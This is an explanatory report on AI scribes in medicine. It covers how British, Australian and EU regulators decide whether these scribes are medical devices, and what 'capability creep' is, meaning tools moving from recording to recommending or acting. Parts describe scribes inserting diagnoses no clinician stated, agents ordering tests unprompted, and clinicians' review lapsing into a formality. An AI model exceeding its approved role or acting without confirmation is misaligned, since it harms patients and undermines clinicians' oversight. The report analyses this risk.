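# Capability creep: when AI documentation tools begin to recommend and act

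## AI scribes and how medical device law decides what to regulate

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the record. Regulators also call these products ambient scribes, digital scribes or ambient voice technology. Doctors adopt them to spend less time typing. Regulators in Great Britain and Australia leave the simplest ones outside medical device law because they regard writing down a conversation as clerical work. Some of these products later gain functions well beyond clerical work, which makes them a leading example of capability creep, where a tool's role in practice grows beyond the one it was approved, bought or exempted for.

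Suppose a general practice buys an AI scribe to write its notes, and the maker describes the product as an administrative aid that gives no clinical advice. An update then adds an option for "generated insights", which gives doctors a suggested diagnosis and some treatment options along with the usual summary. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), includes an almost identical product among its nine worked examples. The agency considers it a medical device, whatever disclaimers come with it.

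At least one maker is moving in this direction. The Australian trade publication The Medical Republic reported in *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) that Heidi Health, whose scribe is popular with general practitioners (GPs), had announced Heidi Evidence, a module that can analyse a consultation summary and make recommendations about it.

### From microphone to patient record

*Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that emergency doctors in Alberta, Canada, helped design. The doctor opens a session in a web browser and records the consultation. A speech recognition model transcribes the audio. The software then sends the transcript to a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to write new text in response to instructions. It also sends a template for the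 kind of note the doctor wants, such as a full visit or a handover. The model returns a structured draft, which the doctor reads, corrects and copies into the patient's record.

In Alberta that last step is copy and paste, because the scribe has no connection to the record system. Other products remove the step. Epic, the largest American vendor of patient record software, now has a scribe inside its own program. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) reports this from an Amsterdam hospital that adopted the scribe early. In the UK, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of the GPs currently using a scribe had it integrated into their computer system.

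The doctor's check matters because language models produce false information. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns that scribes can fabricate a diagnosis, drop or add steps in a treatment plan, and confuse words like "medication" and "mediation". In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a UK survey from August 2025, 45 of 141 scribe users said they saw errors often or always, and 20 of those described errors with significant or critical implications. These figures reflect users' impressions rather than an audit of their notes.

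The model inside an AI scribe is usually a general-purpose one. Alberta's pilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the health service has since moved mainly to Anthropic's Claude models. According to Vaid and colleagues, the switch required a configuration change but no re-engineering. The software around the model makes the product a scribe: the instruction sent with each transcript, the templates, the options on the screen, and any filters the maker has added. If the instruction changes from "summarise this conversation as a clinic note" to "list the conditions that could explain these symptoms", the same model, given the same transcript, will write a differential diagnosis, which is a doctor's list of possible explanations.

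The maker can make that change in an update, and the MHRA observes that the underlying technology is flexible enough for manufacturers to add more complex uses quickly. Users can sometimes make it too. In Alberta, 82 of the 197 pilot users customised at least one template. Such customisation is ordinary, but a free-text box will also accept other requests. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for health service buyers, warns that users may unintentionally push a scribe beyond its purpose, and says suppliers should provide guardrails against requests for diagnoses.

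Some doctors already make such requests. Of the 216 current users who described to Derksen and colleagues how they used their scribe, 20 (9%) mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or cross-checking a management plan. The true share could well be higher, because users chose what to mention in an open answer.

### How many doctors use a scribe

Estimates vary, partly because survey questions differ. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 UK GPs were using a scribe (43% after weighting), and that those users ran it in 60% of their consultations on average. Nearly three quarters of the sample were under 45, compared with about 57% of GPs in England. The earlier survey in *Ambient AI in primary care*, from August 2025, put use at 14% of 1,003 GPs. Some of the gap is probably growth, but the two surveys drew on different groups of doctors, so it would be rash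 to conclude that use nearly tripled.

Australian estimates of how many GPs use AI scribes differ largely because the surveys worded the question differently. *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reported that use rose from 22% in August 2024 to about 40% in November 2025, based on a reader poll by newsGP, a news service for Australian GPs. A May 2026 survey of 1,535 GPs, published by The Medical Republic, found 18.7%. The newsGP poll asked about scribes "in your general practice", so a doctor could answer yes because a colleague had one. The later survey asked whether doctors used a scribe themselves when consulting, so its figure is the better estimate of personal use. It is still more than double the roughly 8% The Medical Republic found in October 2024.

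American surveys from early 2026 agree more closely. Doximity, which sells a scribe, found 29% of physicians using ambient listening or scribe tools in January, up from 20% the previous April. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found 28% using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category broader than scribes. Hospitals have adopted the tools faster than doctors have. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) puts adoption at 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals that used Epic in June 2025, or 62.6%, though the count includes every hospital whose parent organisation had only begun to install a scribe.

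### Qualification and classification

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The MHRA regulates them in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Australia's regulator is the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), part of the federal health department. In the EU, Regulation 2017/745 sets the rules, national authorities rather than a single agency enforce them, and independent organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier products.

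All of these systems can treat a program as a medical device, usually called software as a medical device. The term means software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a physical device, such as an app that examines a photograph of a mole for signs of melanoma. It excludes the code that runs an infusion pump, because that code is part of the pump.

Qualification is the decision whether a product is a medical device. It depends on intended use (called intended purpose in the UK, the EU and Australia), which is the purpose a maker gives its product, as inferred in law from claims, instructions and other evidence. Under the British regulations, medical purposes include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment and alleviation of disease. Australia's TGA uses a similar list and says a scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations,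 triages or monitors patients, or generates clinical conclusions.

Software is not a medical device merely because it is used in a clinic. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces a medical text on screen. A doctor may well use it to reach a diagnosis, but the software's own purpose is to display the text, so it is not a device. The agency applies the same reasoning to a program that summarises a meeting of clinical experts and to a scribe that transcribes or summarises a consultation for the doctor to review. The scribe with the "insights" option is a device because it offers diagnoses and treatments of its own.

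NHS England and the MHRA have not always agreed on whether summarising makes a scribe a medical device. NHS England had told buyers that summarising with generative AI counted as "high functionality" and would likely make a scribe a device. It also required suppliers on its national registry to hold at least the lowest class of device registration. In its guidance of 29 July 2026, the MHRA took the view that summarising does not make a scribe a device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter the two bodies signed jointly the same day, passed that view on to hospitals. NHS buyers were therefore told that the same software, previously considered a likely device, was not one.

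Products that qualify as medical devices are then classified by risk, which determines how much checking they need. Great Britain has four classes, rising from I through IIa and IIb to III, and two rules mostly determine which class a scribe falls into. Rule 10 puts a device in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts all other active devices, including software, in class I.

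Much therefore depends on what "direct diagnosis" means. The MHRA considers software to allow direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for making one, or if its maker claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. The agency's example is a class IIa scribe that estimates from the consultation how likely the patient is to have a disease, where clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment.

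The MHRA does not assign a class to the "insights" product. It would probably be class IIa, because a maker that advertises suggested diagnoses is claiming that its product supports diagnostic work. A scribe that suggested only follow-up appointments or treatments would be harder to classify, and under the wording of the two rules it might stay in class I.

### Duties on each side of the line

When a product qualifies as a medical device, its maker takes on several duties. In Britain, the maker must register the device with the MHRA. In Australia, the device must be in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before anyone imports, exports or supplies it, unless it is exempt. The maker also needs evidence, which in Australia must show that the product meets the Essential Principles, a set of legal requirements for safety and performance. After the product goes on sale, the maker must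 monitor how it performs and report problems, a duty called post-market monitoring.

British rules require medical devices in class IIa and above to have a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that assesses the product (a notified body does the same job for the European CE mark). For a class I device, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules. A scribe can therefore be properly registered as a class I medical device and sold without outside certification.

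Makers that ignore these duties face enforcement that escalates from education and warning letters to removal from the register, and then to civil penalties and criminal prosecution, according to Harradine's presentation for the TGA, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the agency has begun this process with scribes.

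A scribe that does not qualify as a medical device is still subject to other laws. In Australia, the TGA lists privacy, cyber security and consumer law, state laws on recording conversations, and the professional rules that make practitioners answerable for what goes into the record. In England, NHS England expects the organisation that adopts a scribe to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, write a safety case and assess the risks to patients' data. The supplier must meet a separate clinical safety standard. These requirements do not include a check by a device regulator on whether the product's clinical content is sound.

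Buyers are responsible for much of the work. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to make sure clinicians review every output before relying on it, and that someone looks at any change in function that might alter a product's legal status. They also ask for contracts that let the organisation manage such changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

Most practices are probably not set up for this. When Derksen and colleagues asked current users why they had chosen their scribe, 63% cited a colleague's recommendation and 26% said their practice had commissioned it. In the Australian survey reported by The Medical Republic, 75% of GPs said their practice had no policy on governing AI. Meanwhile, the July letter urges NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect to the patient record, and NHS England expects later versions to help order medicines and diagnostic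 tests.

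## Where recording ends and recommending begins

An AI scribe can write a note, suggest a diagnosis or order a test. These roles differ in what the tool adds to what the clinician has said or decided.

A tool is recording when every clinical statement it produces comes from the consultation or the patient's existing record, even if the tool shortens or rearranges that material. It is recommending when it suggests something the clinician has not said or decided, such as a possible diagnosis or an extra test, and leaves the clinician to accept or reject it. It is acting when it carries out a step in other software, such as placing an order or sending a message, without waiting for the clinician to confirm it.

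None of these roles is a legal category, because the test in device law is whether a product has a medical purpose. In Great Britain and Australia, though, regulators draw the line between devices and other products close to the boundary between recording and recommending, and most of the argument about AI scribes concerns products near it.

### One consultation, five tools

A patient tells her doctor that she feels tired and takes ibuprofen every day. Without saying why, the doctor asks for a blood count, a routine test that would show whether she is anaemic. Neither of them mentions that ibuprofen can cause slow bleeding in the stomach, and that this can lead to anaemia, which makes people tired.

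Five versions of a scribe would handle this conversation differently.

| Version | What the tool produces | What it adds | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A word-for-word transcript | Nothing | Recording |
| 2 | A short note: tiredness, daily ibuprofen, blood count requested | A choice of what to keep and how to word it | Recording, though critics dispute this |
| 3 | An order form for the blood count, ready for the doctor to sign | A different format | Recording |
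| 4 | The note, plus a suggestion of possible bleeding and further tests, such as iron levels | A possible cause, and tests the doctor had not named | Recommending |
| 5 | Orders for those further tests, already sent to the laboratory | The same ideas, and the decision to go ahead with them | Acting |

It helps to ask separately who chose an action and who carried it out. In version 3, the doctor named the test and nothing happens until the doctor signs, so the order form is not necessarily a bigger step than the summary in version 2, even though it leads to a blood test. If the tool sent the form to the laboratory by itself, it would be acting without having recommended anything. Version 5 goes further, because the software both selects the tests and orders them.

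### What the regulators count as recording

The MHRA's July 2026 guidance places products like versions 1 to 3 outside device law and products like versions 4 and 5 inside it. Five of its nine worked examples are products the agency does not regulate, and in each a clinician reviews the tool's draft. Products that produce transcripts and summaries stay outside device law on the condition that the maker does not intend them to offer anything "beyond what was discussed during the encounter".

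Another unregulated product sorts information from the consultation into problem lists, medication lists or order sets for the clinician to confirm, as version 3 does with the order form. Yet another drafts letters and discharge summaries, and can use the patient's electronic record as well as the conversation. The MHRA adds that the maker of either product must not intend it to "derive or recommend any new information" that would affect the clinician's decisions.

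The remaining example of an unregulated tool suggests clinical codes, the standard labels that record systems use for symptoms, conditions and procedures. It matches codes only to terms that someone used in the conversation. For the tired patient, it could suggest the code for tiredness but not the one for anaemia, which it would have to infer because nobody has said that she is anaemic.

In one MHRA example, a product drafts a report from the patient's test results and either the consultation or the clinician's dictation. It is a device because it also analyses the data and suggests diagnoses, much as version 4 does when it raises possible bleeding. Copying the results into a template would not make it a device. The MHRA notes that such a product may show little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician relies on the output rather than on their own knowledge. The agency does not say whether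 a product that showed more of its reasoning would still be a device. It also classes a scribe that chooses and orders follow-up tests without a clinician as a device, so version 5 is one too.

Very small changes can take a tool from recording to recommending. Suppose the order form has a box for the reason for the test, and the doctor gave none. A tool that copies in "tiredness" is still recording, but one that writes "suspected anaemia" has supplied a diagnosis that the doctor never voiced, even if the doctor was thinking it.

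Reminders raise the same problem. The MHRA allows a structuring tool to flag "potentially missing data", which plainly covers a prompt about a blank dosage field but less easily covers a prompt to ask whether the patient has noticed black stools. Black stools can be a sign of stomach bleeding, and the question is worth asking only because of a suspicion about the ibuprofen. Australia's regulator, the TGA, is more specific. Its list of administrative functions limits such checks to incomplete documentation, such as empty fields, unfinished forms and missing administrative information.

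The TGA also assesses scribes function by function, and accepts that one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. A chatbot inside the scribe is administrative if it helps the doctor find the patient's last blood count. It becomes a device function if the doctor asks why the patient is tired and it offers a conclusion the doctor had not reached. Displaying a reference page on the side effects of ibuprofen is also administrative, but using that page to suggest a diagnosis for the patient is not.

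The two regulators' wording also differs on whose statements count. The MHRA limits a summary to whatever came up in the encounter, whoever said it. The TGA's general description covers scribes that add no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. Suppose a patient asks whether her ibuprofen could be making her bleed, and the doctor moves on without answering. A note that she asked is an ordinary record. A note that lists "possible bleeding" under the doctor's assessment stays within what came up in the encounter, but it credits the doctor with a conclusion the doctor never reached. The TGA's wording excludes this kind of addition more clearly than the MHRA's does.

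### Whether a summary already interprets

All of these tests detect what the tool has added, but a summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose version 2 writes only "Tired. Blood count requested." Both statements are true, and the tool has recommended nothing. But a second doctor who reads the note will not learn about the ibuprofen and, if the test shows anaemia, may take longer to suspect a bleed. A better summary would keep the ibuprofen, but the tool would then be treating it as relevant when the doctor never said it was. Whether the tool keeps or omits the ibuprofen, it influences what the next reader will know.

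Selecting what goes into a note is interpretation in a weak sense, because the tool ranks information by importance but does not conclude what is wrong with the patient. Doctors have always made the same kind of selection when writing their own notes. With an AI scribe, the software selects first and the doctor checks the draft, and the doctor can notice a missing fact only by remembering it.

The TGA comes closer than the MHRA to confronting this. It regards summarising a patient's record as administrative if the tool does so "without assessing its clinical significance". Its example of a letter-drafting tool closely follows the MHRA's but adds the condition that the product does not determine what is relevant in the patient's electronic record. It is hard to see how any tool could condense ten years of records into a one-page letter without deciding what is relevant.

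Under the TGA's table of functions, selecting and prioritising are device functions only where they serve to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. On that reading, a tool can choose what belongs in a letter without being a device, as long as it suggests no diagnosis or treatment. But that reading does not fit easily with the letter example, so makers whose scribes condense long histories have reason to be unsure whether their products count as devices in Australia.

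How much this matters depends partly on how often AI summaries leave out something important. *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (Blatti, 2025) collects several studies of errors in AI-written medical text. The most detailed counts come from Asgari and colleagues, who examined 450 clinical notes written by language models and the transcripts they were based on. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something invented. The researchers rated 44% of these inventions as major, meaning they could adversely affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major.

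That is about 84 major inventions, or roughly one for every five notes, compared with nearly two major omissions for every three notes. The average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29, so the researchers presumably counted an omission only where the missing content belonged in the note. If the proportions are similar in ordinary use, a test that looks only for new content will miss omissions, the more common kind of serious error.

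The figures describe the models' drafts rather than notes that doctors had corrected, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current products may well do better. The counts are also little help in judging whether a scribe is worse than a doctor typing from memory. Blatti cites conflicting results on this. In one study, summaries by language models often outperformed those by medical experts, while in another, human notes contained fewer omissions and inventions.

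Invented content also blurs the line. If version 2 wrongly writes that the doctor suspects a bleed, its output looks like version 4's. The MHRA considers that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, but it expects makers to design products that behave consistently with the stated one. Such an error can therefore put a recommendation in front of a doctor without making the scribe a medical device.

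### How the British position changed

In little more than a year, authorities in Britain have given opposite answers on whether producing summaries makes a scribe a medical device. Lawyers at Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* (2026), trace the uncertainty to the MHRA's February 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, which they consider ambiguous. NHS England issued its first guidance on scribes on 27 April 2025. The solicitor Madelin Sinclair McAusland, in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, took this to mean that a scribe is a device if it produces summaries "used for a medical purpose", and thought that this matched the MHRA's guidance.

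In the second version of its guidance, NHS England said that generating AI summaries would likely make a scribe a medical device. It contrasted these summaries with plain transcripts, which a qualified user can easily verify. It added that tools might also qualify as devices if they generated codes, letters or records that inform clinical decisions, or if anything in the process made the output harder to verify. NHS England developed this part of the guidance with the MHRA.

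After these statements, buyers and suppliers still had work to do. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a study of scribes available to UK clinicians, reports that clinicians lack support when they want to verify a product's regulatory status. In September 2025 the government announced a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose members would include experts from Google and Microsoft as well as clinicians, researchers and patient advocates. The announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, identified a different problem, saying that regulatory uncertainty was holding scribes back.

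The MHRA's July 2026 guidance then removed summaries, letters and explicitly mentioned codes from the doubtful category, provided that a clinician reviews them and the tool suggests nothing new. According to Bristows, NHS England deleted the explanation of device law from its guidance, and the MHRA revised its mental health guidance on the same day. NHS England and the MHRA said in their joint letter that the new position reflected the National Commission's recommendation for a "clear, risk-proportionate approach".

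NHS England and the MHRA interpret the same 2002 regulations differently because they started from different questions. NHS England gave weight to how much the software does with the words and how hard the result is to check. The MHRA asks what the maker intends the output to be used for, and says that a particular technology being present does not settle that. The MHRA's approach is closer to the legal definition, but NHS England's was arguably closer to the risk, because omissions are the errors that someone reading only the summary is least able to see.

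The change meant that makers of scribes that only summarise no longer had to register them with the MHRA or, by law, monitor them after they reached the market. NHS England had required suppliers on its registry to give evidence of such monitoring. Makers of class I devices assess their own products, so patients did not lose an independent check.

Two days after the MHRA published its guidance, the Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* (2026). It argued that scribes identify, interpret and prioritise information as well as transcribing it, and so determine what is important enough to include. In the college's view, this makes them "inference machines". Where a summary informs diagnosis, treatment or coding, the college found it difficult to argue that the software is not supporting decisions. It also warned that responsibility for errors would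 fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. That concern is legitimate, though the college's members have a direct interest in it.

The college's description of summarising is fair, and the counts of omissions support its worry, but its legal argument is weaker. Nearly everything in a patient's record informs later decisions, including notes that a doctor types by hand. If informing a decision were enough to make software a medical device, a word processor could become one whenever a doctor used it to write up a visit. The college makes a stronger point when it says that similar tools may end up with a different status because of their marketing. The MHRA says that a plain summariser becomes a device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis.

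The college wants scribes to do more than clerical work. It says they would be most useful if they were integrated with patient records and worked as part of a "genuinely agentic AI system" that could help clinicians order the right tests. It fears that the MHRA's decision will leave the NHS with tools that cannot work together. That prediction is doubtful, because the joint letter tells NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect to the patient record whatever their regulatory status.

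*Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, by contrast welcomed the clarity of the guidance. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation into the use of scribes in hospitals. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), it called scribes a good example of technology that is accelerating while its implications for patient safety are "not fully understood".

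### The same summary under EU law

Northern Ireland follows EU device rules, so a scribe that summarises could have a different status in Belfast than in Glasgow. The EU has no definitive guidance on these products. Bristows mentions long-standing rumours that Norway's regulator has referred the question to the EU committee that considers borderline products.

The general guidance on software is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. The European Commission has turned the guidance's tests into a flowchart, *Decision steps to assist qualification of Medical Device Software (MDSW)*. The maker first establishes that the product is software and not, for example, an accessory to another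 device. The maker then asks whether the software does more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it, whether it does this for the benefit of individual patients, and finally whether it has a medical purpose as EU law defines one.

Software that summarises the ibuprofen consultation clearly passes most of these steps. It rewrites the conversation, which goes well beyond storing it, and it does so for the care of one patient. The outcome then depends on whether the software has a medical purpose, a question on which NHS England and the MHRA disagreed.

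Both sides can cite the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance. Software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. However, word processing and data parsing are not medical purposes, and Blatti notes that the group also lists speech-to-text among the communication systems that are generally not devices. The group adds that the risk of harm to patients does not determine whether software qualifies as a device. Even strong evidence that summaries omit important facts therefore cannot by itself make a summariser a device in the EU.

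Blatti argues that documentation and summarising tools are medical devices under EU law, while acknowledging that earlier scholars tended to think otherwise. Blatti reasons that these tools come between the raw clinical data and the doctor's final judgment, and that they supply the knowledge from which the doctor works, even though they do not name the disease. Blatti also points to language models built for medicine, such as Google's MedGemma. The law excludes general-purpose software, but makers that use specialised medical models will find it harder to rely on that exclusion.

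It is unclear whether contributing to a diagnosis gives a tool a diagnostic purpose. Blatti concedes that the maker defines the intended purpose and that the classification rules give no weight to actual use. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that the purpose the maker defines must be specifically medical, so use in a medical context is not enough. A company that consistently presents its scribe as a documentation aid therefore has a reasonable case that it is not selling a medical device.

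If a scribe is a device, EU law classifies it more strictly than British law does, making class I much harder to reach. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software belongs in class IIa or higher if it provides information used to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. According to EU guidance, this generally applies to all software with a medical purpose.

Sweden's Medical Products Agency has applied Rule 11 to an AI scribe, according to its maker, Tandem Health. *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (Tandem Health, 2026) summarises a preliminary inspection report on the scribe, which the company had placed in class I. The inspectors reviewed marketing claims and technical documents, watched a live demonstration and tested the scribe with simulated consultations. They concluded that it belonged in at least class IIa. According to Tandem, they reasoned that the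 scribe infers and structures clinical information rather than merely transcribing it, and that the finished notes inform decisions in the patient's later care. The company's own risk file also listed delayed diagnosis caused by misinterpreted information as a possible harm.

Tandem has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which it acknowledges. It obtained class IIa certification on 21 May 2026, published the inspectors' findings six days later, and advertises its product as the first scribe in Europe to reach that class. If other regulators agree with the Swedish agency, competitors in class I will have to obtain the certificate that Tandem already holds. Tandem Health (2025) had already argued for certification, citing NHS England's guidance as a sign that European authorities required it, but the MHRA's decision has since weakened that example. In June 2026 the company also launched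 a clinical decision support product, so it now sells software that makes recommendations as well as its scribe.

The Swedish finding has a narrower legal reach than the headline suggests. Rule 11 determines the class of a product that is already a medical device, and Tandem had already marketed its scribe as one. The finding does not directly settle whether a scribe is a device when its maker denies it. The agency's reasoning could still be a problem for such a maker, because it is partly based on how a note is used after the consultation. A later doctor may well rely on the line about daily ibuprofen when deciding what to do about the patient's anaemia. The Swedish inspectors treated that kind of use as a reason to put the scribe in class IIa, while the MHRA would still regard writing the line as clerical work.

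## What capability creep is and how it happens

A tool can move between recording, recommending and acting after people have started using it. Capability creep occurs when a tool's effective role grows beyond the one for which a regulator approved it, a customer bought it or the law exempted it. The effective role is whatever the tool contributes to decisions in ordinary use, which may be more than its manual describes.

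Showing that a tool has crept requires a record of what it originally did. *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* (MacAndrew, 2026) provides one for MedTalk AI, a scribe that Canberra Health Services has chosen for its emergency departments, clinics and other services. It drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, and clinicians approve each note before it enters the record. It does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment. If a later version proposed a test that no clinician had mentioned, it would exceed that description. Creep could happen most easily in the care plans, because a plan looks unfinished without next steps, and a tool that adds a step the clinician left out is recommending it.

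Regulators, buyers and patients may each have accepted a different role for the same tool. Suppose a maker adds suggested diagnoses to its scribe and registers the new version as a medical device. The regulator has then accepted the larger role, but a hospital that bought the scribe to take notes has not. Patients may be even less aware of the change. The TGA suggests that they ask, before consenting to a scribe, whether it makes recommendations about their care, but an update could make a truthful "no" wrong within months.

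Creep is not always unlawful or harmful. For the tired patient who takes ibuprofen, a suggestion of stomach bleeding could be the software's most useful output. But a practice that chose its scribe to write notes has probably never checked how often such suggestions are right.

### How it differs from similar problems

Privacy scholars use a similar term, function creep, for using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. In *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*, a 2025 article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, the AI governance expert Kobi Leins warned of profound implications if scribe data reached insurers or employers. If a life insurer obtained the tired patient's transcript and raised her premium, that would be function creep, even though the scribe had only recorded the conversation. In capability creep, the tool does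 more with the data, which can stay where it is. Function creep can lead to capability creep, for instance if a maker keeps transcripts to improve its notes and later uses them to train a model that suggests diagnoses.

Off-label use is a clinician's decision to use an approved product for a purpose outside its approval. For example, a dermatologist might check a child's moles with an app approved only for adults. The dermatologist knows the use is off-label and is responsible for it, and the app stays the same for everyone else. The term does not strictly apply to an AI scribe that medical device law does not cover, because the scribe has no approved purpose. Asking such a scribe for a diagnosis once is similar to off-label use, and it becomes creep when it turns into a habit.

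Model drift is a change in a model's performance, usually because the world no longer matches the data it was trained on. A scribe that gets more drug names wrong as new medicines come into use has drifted, but it is still only recording. Harradine lists drift among the problems that make AI riskier than other medical software. The line between drift and creep is less clear for systems that keep changing after release. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that adaptive or generative AI can alter what a device does "with or without direct manufacturer oversight".

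If an AI scribe wrongly writes once that the doctor suspects a bleed, and the doctor deletes the line, the scribe has made an error but its role hasn't changed. Its role grows, although nobody planned it, when similar lines appear in every tenth note and doctors start ordering tests because of them.

### Five routes

A tool's role can grow in at least five ways, and some of them are much easier to see from outside than others.

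| Route | Who causes it | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The maker adds a feature | The maker | The feature itself, release notes and sales material |
| The tool gains a connection to records or ordering systems | The maker and the buyer, often with the record system's vendor | Little, because contracts and technical documents are mostly private |
| Marketing claims grow | The maker | A great deal, because advertisements and websites are public |
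| Users ask a general model for more | Clinicians | Almost nothing, though the maker may have logs |
| Review becomes a formality | Clinicians, and the managers who set their workload | Nothing without an audit of drafts against signed notes |

The simplest form of capability creep is a new feature, but makers do not always update their paperwork to cover it. The TGA describes a maker whose statement of intended purpose mentions only summaries, while its sales or user material discusses an option to regenerate a summary with insights. Comparing the two documents would show both the original purpose and how the product has moved beyond it. *TGA regulation and AI scribes*, published by the scribe maker Lyrebird Health, warns that suppliers who move into interpretation without updating their regulatory status take on a compliance risk, which passes to the practices using their products.

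Connecting a scribe to other software can expand its role even if its language model stays the same. A scribe that can read the patient's record can compare old results and diagnoses with today's conversation. With permission to write to the record, it can save notes, and with access to the ordering system, it can request tests. Buyers have good reasons to want these connections, since copying and pasting takes time and can put a note in the wrong patient's file. Leins told Information Age that a scribe should be reviewed again whenever it is "modified, connected, or repurposed".

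Marketing can cause capability creep without any change to the software. The TGA and the MHRA treat a plain summariser as a medical device once its maker claims that it guides diagnosis, but the tool's role in practice grows only if doctors believe the claim. A doctor who believes it might assume that anything missing from the summary was unimportant, which is a poor assumption because AI notes often omit things.

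Users can also expand a tool's role. The TGA's 2025 report found that they frequently use AI products beyond their original scope, in situations where nobody has validated the performance. With a scribe, this may only require adding a heading to a template. Suppose a doctor adds "Possible causes", and the model fills it in for every patient, including those for whom the doctor suggested no cause aloud. A colleague who copies the template may not realise that the suggestions come from the software. The maker might discover the misuse in its logs, but it has mixed incentives because popular misuse also shows what customers would pay for. The TGA expects makers to reduce foreseeable misuse through design before they rely on warnings.

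The remaining route to capability creep is that people stop checking the tool's output carefully. The TGA's report describes users who become complacent and check outputs less rigorously after a brief "trial" period. If a doctor signs every draft unread, the scribe determines what the record includes and how it is worded. Requiring a signature on a drafted order is a safeguard only if the doctor reads the order. This kind of creep is probably hardest to resist when the tool is good, because a doctor who has found no mistakes in fifty notes has little reason to read the next one closely. It is also hard to measure. If an audit finds that doctors sign most drafts unchanged, they may not be reading them, or the drafts may be right.

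Few doctors seem to have instructions about any of this. *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 772 Australian clinicians in which 85% said they used AI without formal guidance and 86% used it daily or several times a week. Heidi, the scribe maker, ran the survey and may have reached mostly people who already liked AI, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about clinicians in general. The lack of guidance is still a concern because frequent users are the most likely to need it.

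### Why makers add features

Heidi's plans show the commercial appeal of moving beyond documentation. In 2025 its chief executive, Thomas Kelly, told Information Age that the product had no features that would make it a medical device, and that the company would engage with the TGA if it introduced any. A year later the company raised A$480 million (US$340 million) to turn its scribe into a "care partner" that suggests clinical decisions and takes "supervised action", according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026). Kelly said that "the ambition was always bigger than writing doctor's notes". Heidi's revenue had grown from A$1.4 million to A$71 million in two years, and the funding round valued the company at A$1.27 billion. At that valuation, investors expect much more growth, which a product that only writes notes may not provide.

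Heidi has announced its plans openly, and if it gets any approvals its new functions need, regulators will have no grounds to object. Buyers who chose it for taking notes will still have to decide whether they want those functions. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told Information Age that AI agents would inevitably do things their developers had not expected or tested.

Competition also encourages companies to add functions beyond note-taking. Many companies can now build a competent note-taker on someone else's language model, and medical record vendors such as Epic include scribes in their own software. A company that sells only a note-taker has to compete with all of them on price or quality, so it benefits from offering a function the others lack. Information Age reported that by 2025 some systems could already suggest treatments, make follow-up phone calls and propose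 billing opportunities. Emily Powell, medical director of the company behind a rival scribe called i-scribe, told the magazine that the market was crowded and that some products did "cross that line" into giving diagnostic advice.

New features are also cheap to build, since a new instruction to the same model may be enough, while regulatory approval costs much more. The TGA's report says developers probably see the time and cost of regulation as disproportionate to the cost of making the software. It also says some developers believe software poses little risk if a human is in the loop or if it only outputs information. Some developers told the agency that healthcare providers should validate the outputs themselves, but limited access to information about the data used to train or test their products.

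Some makers add features to meet demand, not to avoid the rules. Doctors ask for help with decisions, and the Royal College of Physicians wants scribes that can help doctors order the right tests. But a company that sees an update as a small improvement to its notes may never consider whether the update has made the product a medical device.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Record-keeping software began to influence treatment well before generative AI. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave American doctors a free web-based patient record system and earned money from drug companies, among others. The system displayed alerts about patients' care. On 27 January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, some of which concerned those alerts.

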